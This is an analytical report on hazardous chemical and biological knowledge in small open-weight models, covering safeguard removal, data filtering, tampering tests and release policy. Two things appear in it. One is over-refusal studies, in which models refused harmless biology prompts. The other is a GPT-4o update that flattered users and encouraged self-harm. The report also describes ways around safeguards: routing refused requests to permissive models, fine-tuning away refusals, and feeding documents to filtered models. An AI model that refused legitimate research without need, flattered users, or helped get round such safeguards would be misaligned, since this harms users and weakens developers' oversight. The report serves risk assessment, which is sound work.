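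One case began when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would alter a virus in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity. Anthropic's investigators then found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. They banned the associated accounts and shared their findings with other AI companies and governments. The operator regained access within days, and later changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

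In another case, filters on the stronger models limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest ones. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with those models over several weeks, but Anthropic estimates that they gave mainly clerical help. The filters interfered little with two projects on toxins, which went ahead. Anthropic says this was by design, because the filters are meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these projects involved new compounds with possible medical uses.

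So hosting a model gives the company a chance to notice a problem, limit the help it provides and warn others, but does not reliably stop a determined user. If the same scientists had used only a model on their own computers, Anthropic would have had nothing to investigate.

The platform's use of other models also shows how an open-weight model could weaken a hosted model's protection. Anthropic does not say whether the more permissive models had public weights, but a local model without refusals could fill the same role. In a separate case involving electronic warfare software, a user ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. Anthropic could ban the user's accounts but could not cut off access to the self-hosted model. A small model's contribution in such a case would depend on its abilities, and the researcher confined to weak models seems to have gained little from them.

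Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, and a developer cannot run such a programme for weights that anyone can download. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells access to hosted models. It also withheld the names of the institutions and countries in its cases, so outsiders cannot easily check its account. But even if Anthropic misjudged some cases, a developer can investigate only the activity it can see, and it cannot see what people do with downloaded weights on their own computers.

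### How well refusals hold

In a 2026 study of several open-weight models, RAND found that removing their safeguards was cheap and that many capable actors could do it. FAR.AI's tests of Llama and Qwen models showed that models keep their knowledge after the safeguards are removed.

People can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it, as a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues found. When a company fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records, the training adjusts many of the weights that refusals depend on, even though the company is not trying to change how the model handles dangerous requests.

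*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in circuit breaking, which developers apply after pretraining to disrupt a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. Earlier research had rated it among the most durable safeguards of this kind, but further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly made it ineffective.

Once the weights are public, users can share altered copies that the developer does not control. If Google finds a fault in Gemma, it can correct its own version but not the many variants users have made. Someone who downloads a variant may not know whether it still refuses harmful requests.

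Even an unaltered model can refuse the wrong prompts. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) tested five small models, with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters, on 75 biology prompts: 23 harmless, 30 about research with both good and bad uses, and 22 related to hazards. Llama 3.2 1B best distinguished harmless prompts from hazard-related ones, refusing 30% of the harmless prompts and 91% of the hazard-related ones. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Phi-3-mini refused 95% of the hazard-related prompts, but also more than 80% of the harmless ones.

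Gemma 2 2B refused none of the 75 prompts and gave evasive answers to every hazard-related one. In a follow-up with different prompts, it refused 67 of 100 hazard-related ones, so the original result partly reflects how DeLeeuw wrote the original prompts. He also kept them all mild enough for a university lecture, so a refusal was not always the right response.

DeLeeuw suggests that some models respond more to a subject's legal status and notoriety than to its danger. To test this, he asked three of the models about psilocybin, the drug in "magic mushrooms", which is illegal under US federal law but has low toxicity. Gemma 2 refused 25 to 50% of the questions about growing the mushrooms, though it had refused none of the questions about hazard-related biology. It also refused none about growing cannabis, which was in the same federal category as psilocybin, so legal status alone does not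 explain the psilocybin refusals.

This is weak evidence for a general pattern. Each of these percentages comes from three or four prompts per run, so 25% can mean a single refusal. DeLeeuw did the project in a weekend and describes this part as a pilot. Llama refused none of the psilocybin questions but most of the hazard-related biology questions, which is what a well-aimed safeguard should do. Qwen refused many psilocybin questions, but even more of the hazard-related prompts.

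*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a larger test of hosted models with 107 tasks, found a similar problem. Models refused legitimate research more often than requests written to represent threats, apparently because the safeguards reacted more to wording than to purpose. In most set-ups, the provider's filter caused more of the refusals than the model did. If the same is true of other models, publishing a model's weights removes the larger part of its protection, the provider's filter, even if nobody tampers with the model.

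### Leaving the knowledge out

Pretraining data filtering removes hazardous documents before training, so the model can provide much less hazardous information if its refusals fail. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and others with unfiltered data.

Their filter had two stages:

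1. A simple text search checked every document against a list of biological terms. The researchers had used another language model to compile the list from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. The search cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents. It flagged the rest because they contained at least two of the terms.
2. A small language model, trained to recognise the targeted material, read the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove.

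The second stage matters because many flagged documents are harmless. A public-health leaflet may mention pathogens only to tell people to cover their mouths when they cough.

The strong version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the search had flagged. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final part that used higher-quality data. The weak version did the same in the main part but used both stages in the final part, where it removed 5.0%. In both cases, the filtered models were trained on some of the remaining documents more than once to make up the difference. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

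O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the WMDP biology questions. The filtered models scored about the same as random guessing when they had to complete an answer without seeing a list of options. They did better when shown the options, but still worse than the unfiltered model. Filtering caused no apparent loss on tests of common sense, text completion and general knowledge outside biology.

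Filtering the training data of a current commercial model would be harder than it was in this test. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on WMDP biology, compared with 75% for Qwen-2.5 7B, so there was less knowledge to keep out. Commercial models also train on trillions of tokens, so a filter could miss more hazardous documents.

Removing only some of the relevant data may achieve little. OpenAI reduced the biology data in gpt-oss's training set, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the model's biology scores were not below the expected trend.

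Tamper resistance is usually measured by how much further training a safeguard withstands. Safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often sooner. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That is more than ten times what the other safeguards withstood, but it is still only

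305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.06%

of the text used to train the model in the first place. Training on unrelated text did not bring back the missing knowledge at all.

A user can get around the filter without further training by giving the model relevant documents. The researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of scientific papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. With the summary, the filtered models did well because they could read the facts they had not learned in training. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood every attack.

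Filtering therefore protects against someone who depends on the model's memory, but does much less to stop someone who already has the right papers.

Filtering also has to happen before training, so it cannot help with models that are already public. A developer that trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer, would have to filter those outputs as well.

### Why filtered knowledge returned in a genome model

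In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic about filtering. Their test, BioRiskEval, covers models that learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. They applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, which predicts DNA sequences much as a language model predicts words. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data.

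Wei and colleagues trained Evo 2 on some of the viruses missing from its original training data and found that it learned about a held-back species from that species' close relatives. Within 50 training steps, which took less than one hour on a data-centre chip, its perplexity on the held-back species fell to about the level for harmless sequences of a kind it had originally trained on.

Training on more distant relatives helped much less. When the researchers held back a whole genus, the next larger biological group, 1,000 steps of training lowered perplexity by about 20% in one family of viruses, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another.

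They also tested whether Evo 2 could predict how mutations affect a virus. They scored it by the correlation between its ranking of mutations and the ranking from laboratory experiments, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Further training raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of another model that had trained on viruses. Evo 2 already contained some of this predictive information before the extra training, presumably because the sequences left in its training data follow some of the same biological rules.

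A correlation of 0.164 is still low. Wei and colleagues call it modest and say the model's abilities remain limited and hard to exploit for harm. The comparison is also imperfect because they had no version of Evo 2 trained without the filter, so nobody knows how well such a model would have done.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models with and without viral data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Leaving out the viral data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions of other proteins almost unchanged. Further training on the omitted data restored nearly all of the lost ability, for at most about $80 of computing time.

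The language-model and sequence-model results differ partly because of what each model had to relearn. The facts in a biology exam are fairly separate, and knowing one often does not help with another. Closely related viruses have sequences that overlap heavily, so a few examples teach a model about many others. Maiwald and colleagues found limits to this transfer, since their models mostly needed data from the virus family being tested.

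The tests also differ. A model's perplexity on a sequence can improve quickly without the model becoming more useful. In one of Wei and colleagues' experiments, further training sharply reduced perplexity but made the model only slightly better at predicting how severe an infection would be. Low perplexity did not guarantee practical knowledge in the audit of toxic compounds either.

Much of the disagreement, though, is about what counts as success. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with weaker safeguards and found it far more durable. Wei and colleagues asked whether someone could undo it at a reasonable cost, and found that in some cases they could. The computing costs are all low:

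| Study | Ability tested | Computing time on one chip | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Answering biology questions | 10 hours | $50 |
| Wei and colleagues | Predicting sequences from a related species | 0.7 hours | $3 |
| Wei and colleagues | Predicting the effects of mutations | 29 hours | $116 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Predicting viral proteins | 12–20 hours | $47–79 |

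The first cost is Maiwald and colleagues' estimate for reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which assumes a chip price of $5 an hour. The other costs use their price of $4 an hour for a slightly older chip. The comparison is rough because the studies measured recovery in different ways, but the language model was clearly not much more expensive to restore than the others. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were more durable than other language models, but they were still cheap to change by ordinary standards.

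### How much protection the cost provides

O'Brien and colleagues accept that their result is not very large in absolute terms. They point out that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. They think getting good training data would be harder. The WMDP materials cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they suggest that a comparable set of training documents could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert help. Truly hazardous material might be even harder to collect.

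This argument is stronger for text than for biological sequences, most of which are already in public databases. Even for text, the $200,000 was spent on exam questions as well as documents, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the documents alone. Maiwald and colleagues' estimate of less than $100 leaves out the cost of data. The cost of restoring a language model's knowledge probably lies between the two figures, but nobody has measured it for actually dangerous material.

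Someone who has collected the necessary documents can give them to the model directly, which is easier than retraining it. The scarcity of data therefore protects against both methods, and resistance to fine-tuning adds little once the data is available. That resistance would matter more if someone else published a retrained copy, since people who downloaded it would need neither the documents nor the skill to retrain a model.

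Skill is becoming a weaker barrier. The forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that AI agents will increasingly do the engineering needed to get around a safeguard. Safeguards would then protect only by raising the cost of getting around them, and the costs in the table are already small. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, thinks it is unclear whether developers will ever build tamper-resistant safeguards.

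In Maiwald and colleagues' tests, filtering reduced the abilities of larger models more than those of smaller ones, and the larger models' abilities were harder to restore. The smallest models lost less mainly because they were less capable to begin with.

### Would filtering suit chemistry?

None of these experiments filtered chemistry on its own. Chemistry may be harder to filter than biology because hazardous and industrial knowledge overlap so much. Some of the chemicals the Chemical Weapons Convention lists have large-scale legitimate uses, and a document about one of them is far more likely to be about manufacturing or safety than weapons.

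The idea of withholding chemical data predates the current models. In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2023), Campbell, Herington and White looked for a way to share datasets without helping anyone design new toxic compounds. They proposed adding errors to the sensitive values, such as measures of toxicity, and leaving the rest accurate. Models trained on the altered data made worse predictions in the sensitive range but remained useful elsewhere. Leaving out the sensitive data often worked too.

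That approach suits a table in which each row describes one compound and a researcher can mark which values are sensitive. But in ordinary text, a single paragraph may describe a compound's industrial use, its history as a weapon and the first aid for exposure. The compound may also appear under a chemical name, a trade name, a registry number or one of several structural formulas. A list of forbidden terms would therefore miss some documents and remove many harmless ones.

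Even an accurate filter can remove a lot of ordinary chemistry. Suppose a collection has 1 million documents, of which 20,000 are about chemistry and 100 are hazardous. A filter that catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others would remove

95 hazardous documents and about 10,000 harmless ones.

That is only 1% of the collection, but the mistakes would fall mainly on chemistry, where harmless documents look most like hazardous ones. If all the mistakes fell there, the model would lose about half of its chemistry documents. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a good score on general knowledge could hide serious damage to one subject.

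A finer filter might avoid some of this damage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to keep models from learning medicine without harming their knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens in each document, then either left those tokens in the text without training the model to predict them or replaced them with a placeholder.

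Researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to compare filtering medical tokens out of the training data with filtering out whole documents. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less harm to the models' ability in biology. It was also more effective overall. The largest model with its medical tokens replaced predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power, compared with about one 30th for document filtering. Models trained with token filtering scored close to chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on biology and other subjects. They could still learn to refuse medical questions, so a developer could use both filtering and refusal training.

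This is encouraging for chemistry, but medicine is easier to separate from biology than hazardous chemistry is from industrial chemistry. Medicine has much of its own vocabulary, while hazardous and industrial chemistry share the same compounds, reactions and equipment. The filter would therefore have to select passages by the type of information they contain, not by the compound they mention. It could remove passages about producing or using a compound as a weapon and keep the compound's name, legal status, industrial uses, exposure limits and first aid, so that the model could still warn a technician who was about to handle it.

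Such a filter would keep general knowledge of reactions, because chemists could not use the model without it. A model that reasons well might infer some of the missing information from that knowledge. Medical exams do not directly test whether a model can do this, so a developer would need chemists to check what a filtered model could still work out.

This filter would probably bring only a modest benefit for the smallest models, because they store few of the technical details it would remove. Models near 30 billion parameters store more of them, so it could help more there. In biology, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, so a developer already planning to train a model of that size could reasonably try it on chemistry. The greater burden would be the expert time needed to decide which passages are hazardous and to check that the model can still answer ordinary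 questions about chemical safety.

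## How should hazardous recall count in a release decision?

A developer cannot take back a model's weights once they are published, so it has to judge beforehand what other people could turn the model into. Part of that judgement is what the model recalls about hazardous chemistry or biology. This recall matters most when it clearly exceeds that of similar models that are already public, and much less when anyone can get the same answers by giving an existing model a few documents.

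### A decision that cannot be reversed

A company that hosts a model can watch how people use it and make changes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models it published that August, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month.

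Testing before release therefore has to find problems that a hosted service could fix later, and it has to cover altered versions of the model. A score for the published model describes what an ordinary user gets, but someone planning harm can retrain it, remove its refusals or connect it to a search engine. Casper and colleagues call such changes tampering and argue that developers cannot fully assess an open-weight model's risks without testing for tampering.

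Nobody can test every way an open-weight model could be modified. Safeguards that withstand one kind of tampering can fail against another, and even a standard fine-tuning run involves many choices. The developer has to decide how much skill and money to assume an adversary has, and a different assumption could change the result.

If testers remove an open model's safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them, they largely answer the objection, which some people raise, that testing safeguards is pointless because users can strip them out. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies to this objection that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards. His reply supports having safeguards more than it supports testing them.

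### OpenAI's worst-case study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the best-known test of this kind. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers asked how dangerous a skilled group could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed the group had machine-learning expertise and at least $1 million for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss-120b further, as such a group might, to make it as capable as possible in each field.

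OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. If the retrained gpt-oss was less capable than o3, it was presumably below High too. The open models served as a baseline for what people could already download.

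The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four more tests, run with help from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search. It was generally the most capable of the open models on OpenAI's own tests, though sometimes by very little. Without retraining or web search, gpt-oss had another open model at or near its level on most tests.

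OpenAI reports in the gpt-oss model card that its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High capability level. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. According to the study, these results contributed to the decision to publish, along with factors such as threat models and available safeguards.

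The study provides stronger evidence about gpt-oss's position among open models than about its absolute risk. The researchers did not retrain the other open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated gpt-oss's lead. The conclusion about absolute risk depends on whether OpenAI classified o3 correctly, and on tests that mostly use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The retrained model matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, so there was little margin for error if o3 was close to the High threshold.

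The study also provides little evidence about chemistry, because all eight tests were about biology, even though OpenAI's risk category covers both biological and chemical threats. The researchers did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data, and they acknowledge that doing so might have made the model more capable. Most of the improvement in biology came from web search and from removing the model's refusals, which suggests that stored facts were not the main limit.

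The study tested gpt-oss-120b but not gpt-oss-20b, the version that fits on a home computer. Testing only the more capable model was a sensible shortcut, but it leaves the smaller model's abilities unmeasured.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR's table lists eight as adopted, including only two of the six recommendations for more tests.

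METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether gpt-oss crossed a threshold that OpenAI had set before seeing the results. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

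METR also points to a case outside the study's scope. A biology start-up with more money than the adversary OpenAI imagined might retrain the model for its own work and publish the result, without meaning to help anyone do harm. Retraining a small model costs less, so more companies could do this.

### What other developers report

Few other developers publish this kind of test. In the RAND paper *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that current evaluation practices largely suit closed models and fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" practices (PE1 to PE4). Of the 37 open-weight model families they checked, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four practices and most met none.

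Casper and colleagues reviewed in more detail what developers disclose. They read the documents for the most popular model family from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads among those that released language models in 2025. Most of these families include small models.

| Safety measure | Families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
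| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Training the model to resist tampering | None |
| Releasing the model in stages | None |
| Tracing copies and altered versions | None |

Google, for Gemma 3, and Alibaba, for Qwen3, each described data selection in one to three sentences. Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have taken a measure without mentioning it, but other people cannot use test results that go unreported. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public disclosures that the leading open-weight developers rigorously test their models with the safeguards removed. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argues that only OpenAI has committed to testing versions trained for dangerous tasks, and that evidence of it keeping that commitment is limited.

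A model card is a developer's published description of a model's training, abilities and limits. The card for Meta's current small model, reposted as *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the larger closed model that Meta used to train Muse Glimmer, including the chemical and biological risk assessment that informed that model's launch. Meta says it applies the same standards to its frontier models whether they are open or closed.

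The larger model's results are useful background, since a model trained to imitate it is unlikely to know much more. But they cannot replace tests of the small model, because the same abilities may carry different risks once Meta can no longer monitor their use. Meta's earlier report on its 32-billion-parameter programming model is a better example, as it compared the model's WMDP results with those of other open models.

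*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for model cards. Developers would state whether they repeated their safety tests after distillation, how many test questions they used, and whether a person or another model judged the answers. They would also report whether testing had confirmed that fine-tuning could defeat the safeguards. A developer could report hazardous recall in a few more lines, giving the number of questions, the model's score and the scores of comparable models.

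Many developers of open-weight models report how often the model refuses harmful requests, but this measure is much less useful when anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing. Even before retraining, open models refuse fairly little. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 open and closed models, and the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the prompts about dangerous biology.

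### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI's comparison with other open models tested marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and public sources already allow. The standard makes sense because withholding a model prevents little harm if people can download an equally capable one. It also means that recalling facts anyone can find in a textbook doesn't count against a model.

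A small model may easily pass a release test that compares it with models already available. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* gives Meta's model 6 points on an index of general ability, compared with a median of 12 for open models of similar size. The index does not measure hazardous recall, but the score suggests that an attacker choosing among small models for general ability would probably choose another one.

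How much hazardous recall should count depends on what the developer compares the model with. Someone willing to rent hardware can run an open model with a trillion parameters, which should recall far more than any small one, but only other small models are available to someone who wants to work offline on a laptop. A developer should therefore report how its model compares with both large open models and other small ones.

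Comparing scores can also miss some risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in a similar closed one. If a small model shares weaknesses with the closed model it learned from, publishing it could add this risk even if its own abilities are unremarkable.

The main objection to the marginal-risk standard is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. OpenAI's researchers raise this themselves, warning that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels without any single one making a clear jump. Imprecise tests make the problem worse. Suppose that each new model scores 3 points higher than the previous best on a 400-question test. For two scores near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is

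1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points.

Each developer could honestly report no significant increase, yet after ten releases the best score would be 30 points higher.

An absolute limit would address this, and OpenAI's study used one alongside the marginal comparison. Such a limit works best if the developer publishes it in advance. A developer could also compare every new model with the best open models from a fixed date, which would show how much small increases had added up.

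Defenders of the marginal-risk standard can reply, often correctly, that one cautious developer achieves little if its competitors keep publishing. But every developer can make the same argument, and the baseline keeps rising as a result, so the argument supports shared limits better than it supports having none.

The baseline for recall probably rises slowly among models of a given size, since Li found little sign that newer ones remember more facts. The rising baseline therefore matters mostly for what small models can do with documents and tools, which a recall test alone would not measure. OpenAI warns in its study that even small open models could reach the High capability level if progress continues at a similar pace.

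Developers can often see these changes coming. NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, notes that what closed models can do is a good indication of what open models may do later. SecureBio concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are free. This is a reason to take absolute risk seriously. A developer that publishes an open model much better than the existing ones also gives an alternative to people whom hosted services turn away.

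### What a recall score would add

Current tests do not show clearly what a small model can recall. WMDP is multiple-choice, and OpenAI's worst-case tests combined knowledge with reasoning and, in some cases, web search. In a recall test, the model would have to state facts without answer options or documents, and the score would be most useful alongside other results.

Comparing a model's recall of hazardous compounds with its recall of harmless ones would show whether it knows the hazardous ones unusually well. The audit of toxic compounds did not settle this. If people have written about as much on one set as on the other, much better recall of the hazardous set suggests that the developer's training data favoured hazardous material. Filtering that data might then remove the extra hazardous knowledge without much loss of ordinary chemistry knowledge.

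Asking existing models of the same size the same questions would show how much more the new model recalls. Repeating the questions with reference documents supplied would show how much the model's recall matters to someone who already has the right sources. If two models differ in recall but do equally well with documents, the better recall helps only people without those documents.

### A hypothetical release

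Suppose a developer wants to publish a 12-billion-parameter model it has trained (all numbers here are invented). Chemists write 400 questions about compounds that could serve as weapons, asking only for facts that are safe to discuss, such as a compound's history or legal status. They write another 400 about harmless compounds with a similar amount of published literature. The developer tests its model and the best existing open model of that size, using versions of both that do not refuse.

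| Test | New model | Best existing model of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous chemistry, from memory | 34% | 24% |
| Matched harmless chemistry, from memory | 22% | 23% |
| Hazardous chemistry, with reference documents | 81% | 79% |

The new model recalls hazardous chemistry 12 points better than harmless chemistry. The margin of error on that difference is

1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 400 + 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.06, or 6 points,

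so chance is an unlikely explanation. The existing model scores about the same on both sets, which suggests that the hazardous questions were not simply easier. The new model also recalls 10 points more hazardous chemistry than the existing one, again with a margin of about 6. With documents, the two models differ by only 2 points, which is well within the margin of error.

The new model's extra hazardous knowledge would therefore help someone who has no documents and does not know what to look for. The risk is small, but the knowledge has little obvious benefit for ordinary users, since the model is no better at harmless chemistry. The developer should look for hazardous documents that its training data included or repeated unusually often, filter them out and retrain the model.

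Suppose the retrained model scores 20% on hazardous chemistry and 22% on harmless chemistry. It no longer recalls more than the existing model, and the developer can reasonably publish it. The developer should still test how easily further training brings the knowledge back, because the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would apparently be easy to reverse for someone with the right data. If retraining from scratch is too expensive, the developer could also defend publishing the original, because an existing model given documents does about as well.

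Other results would favour different decisions:

| Hazardous recall | Matched harmless recall | Existing model's hazardous recall | With documents: new model and existing model | Decision favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 23% | 24% | 80% and 79% | Release |
| 34% | 22% | 24% | 81% and 79% | Filter, retrain and test again |
| 25% | 24% | 24% | 93% and 79% | Staged access while experts test it with documents |
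| 52% | 50% | 24% | 95% and 79% | Withhold if further tests show serious help to novices |

A model that scores 93% with documents but has ordinary recall without them is unusually good at using what it reads. Filtering the training data would not change that, so the developer needs to find out whether the ability extends to realistic tasks. Staged access would give experts time to test this before the weights become public.

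A model that recalls half of both the hazardous and the ordinary chemistry facts has more general chemistry knowledge than its competitors. Removing its hazardous knowledge could also remove much of its ordinary chemistry. High recall alone is still a poor reason to withhold the model, because knowing facts is only a small part of making a weapon. The case for withholding it would be strong if tests of a retrained version, ideally with novices, showed that it helped people do something dangerous that existing models did not.

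The document test may understate the value of recall, because the developer chooses the relevant documents, whereas a real user or model has to find them. Human experts search their own field more effectively than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct test in large ones. If it is true, good recall also helps a model find information. The developer could check this by letting both models search a large library for the answers.

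### Releasing in stages

A developer can first offer a model through its own servers, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if nothing alarming turns up. The first two stages give the developer time to notice unexpected uses and strengthen the safeguards while it can still change the release.

If only a handful of people in the world would misuse a model, the few thousand early users of a hosted preview may include none of them. The preview is therefore more useful for giving outside experts time to test the model than for catching attackers. Some research also needs the weights, which a hosted preview does not provide. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* reports that this was true of most of the studies it reviewed that fine-tuned models or examined their internal workings. Sharing the weights with vetted researchers would meet this need, but a small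 model fits on a memory stick, and one leaked copy would end the developer's control.

Casper and colleagues discuss several technical ways to keep partial control of a released model. A developer could keep part of the model on its own server, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and users could no longer work offline. Encryption that lets a model run without revealing its weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and even the smallest models considered here are much larger. Tying a model to particular secure hardware would exclude many people who use small models because these models run on ordinary computers.

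For a small model, the most practical form of staged release is a hosted preview followed by access for vetted researchers. The developer should decide beforehand how long each stage will last and which results would stop the release. Staging cannot reduce the risk from models that are already public. Özcan and colleagues want investment in society's preparedness alongside controls on models, and preparedness could help with the risk from both new and already public models.

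### Do small models deserve the expense?

A determined attacker can use a more capable model, which weakens the case for expensive tests of small ones. OpenAI's worst-case study assumed a computing budget that many universities and small companies could not afford. If every developer had to test on that budget, some would stop publishing models. Researchers and people who need private tools would then lose useful models, with little gain in safety.

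Supporters of testing can point to how widely small models spread. Gemma alone has passed a billion downloads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says many users lack the skill or motive to remove a model's safeguards, but with some small models they would not need to. SecureBio found that many of the models that rarely refused dangerous prompts were older or smaller.

Downloads alone are a poor measure of the danger, though. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of a model's users want to cause serious harm and 95 of them could easily use something better. The release adds risk mainly through the other five, and only to the extent that the model helps them. Wide distribution probably increases the number of people in that smaller group, because some people will use whatever is already on their phone, but the risk does not grow in proportion to downloads.

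*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026) addresses the general problem of how much testing to require. According to a summary of the same title from Irregular, a company run by one of the coauthors, the paper proposes a three-step check of whether an evaluation justifies its burden on the developer, which includes computing, staff time and disruption to the release.

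A recall test should do well on such a check because it is fairly cheap. WMDP cost about $48 a question to develop. At that rate, the 800 questions in the example would cost

800 × $48 ≈ $38,000.

If an independent institute kept the questions private and used them for 37 model families, the number RAND reviewed, writing them would cost about $1,000 per family. Experts would also have to mark the answers, and questions that aren't multiple-choice might cost more to write, but even several times this amount would be far below the budget in OpenAI's study.

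Developers of small general-purpose models should run a shared recall test, with and without documents, on a version of the model that does not refuse. A full worst-case study makes sense for the most capable model in a family, and for a small model that clearly outperforms existing models of its size on hazardous questions. A small model trained on specialised chemical or biological data should have its own study, because results from a larger general-purpose model could underestimate what it can recall.

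## Which laws and controls reach small models?

AI safety laws put their heaviest duties on models trained with very large amounts of computation, and small models fall well below the thresholds. In the EU, a developer that gives away a small model's weights must generally have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data, but does not have to test the model for hazardous knowledge. Governments could tighten the rules for future releases, but they can do very little about copies that people already have. Controls on the chemicals, organisms and DNA needed for a weapon still work regardless of which model someone used.

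### Counting the computation

Regulators measure training in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Developers estimate the total as

6 × parameters × training tokens.

To predict one token, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter, which makes six. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

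6 × 7 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²³ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this threshold, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in both California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027. The table assumes that every model was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

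| Parameters | Operations | Times below the EU's 10²⁵ | Times below the states' 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9.0 × 10²² | 110 | 1,100 |
| 7 billion | 6.3 × 10²³ | 16 | 160 |
| 12 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 | 93 |
| 30 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 37 |

A 30-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach even the EU's figure.
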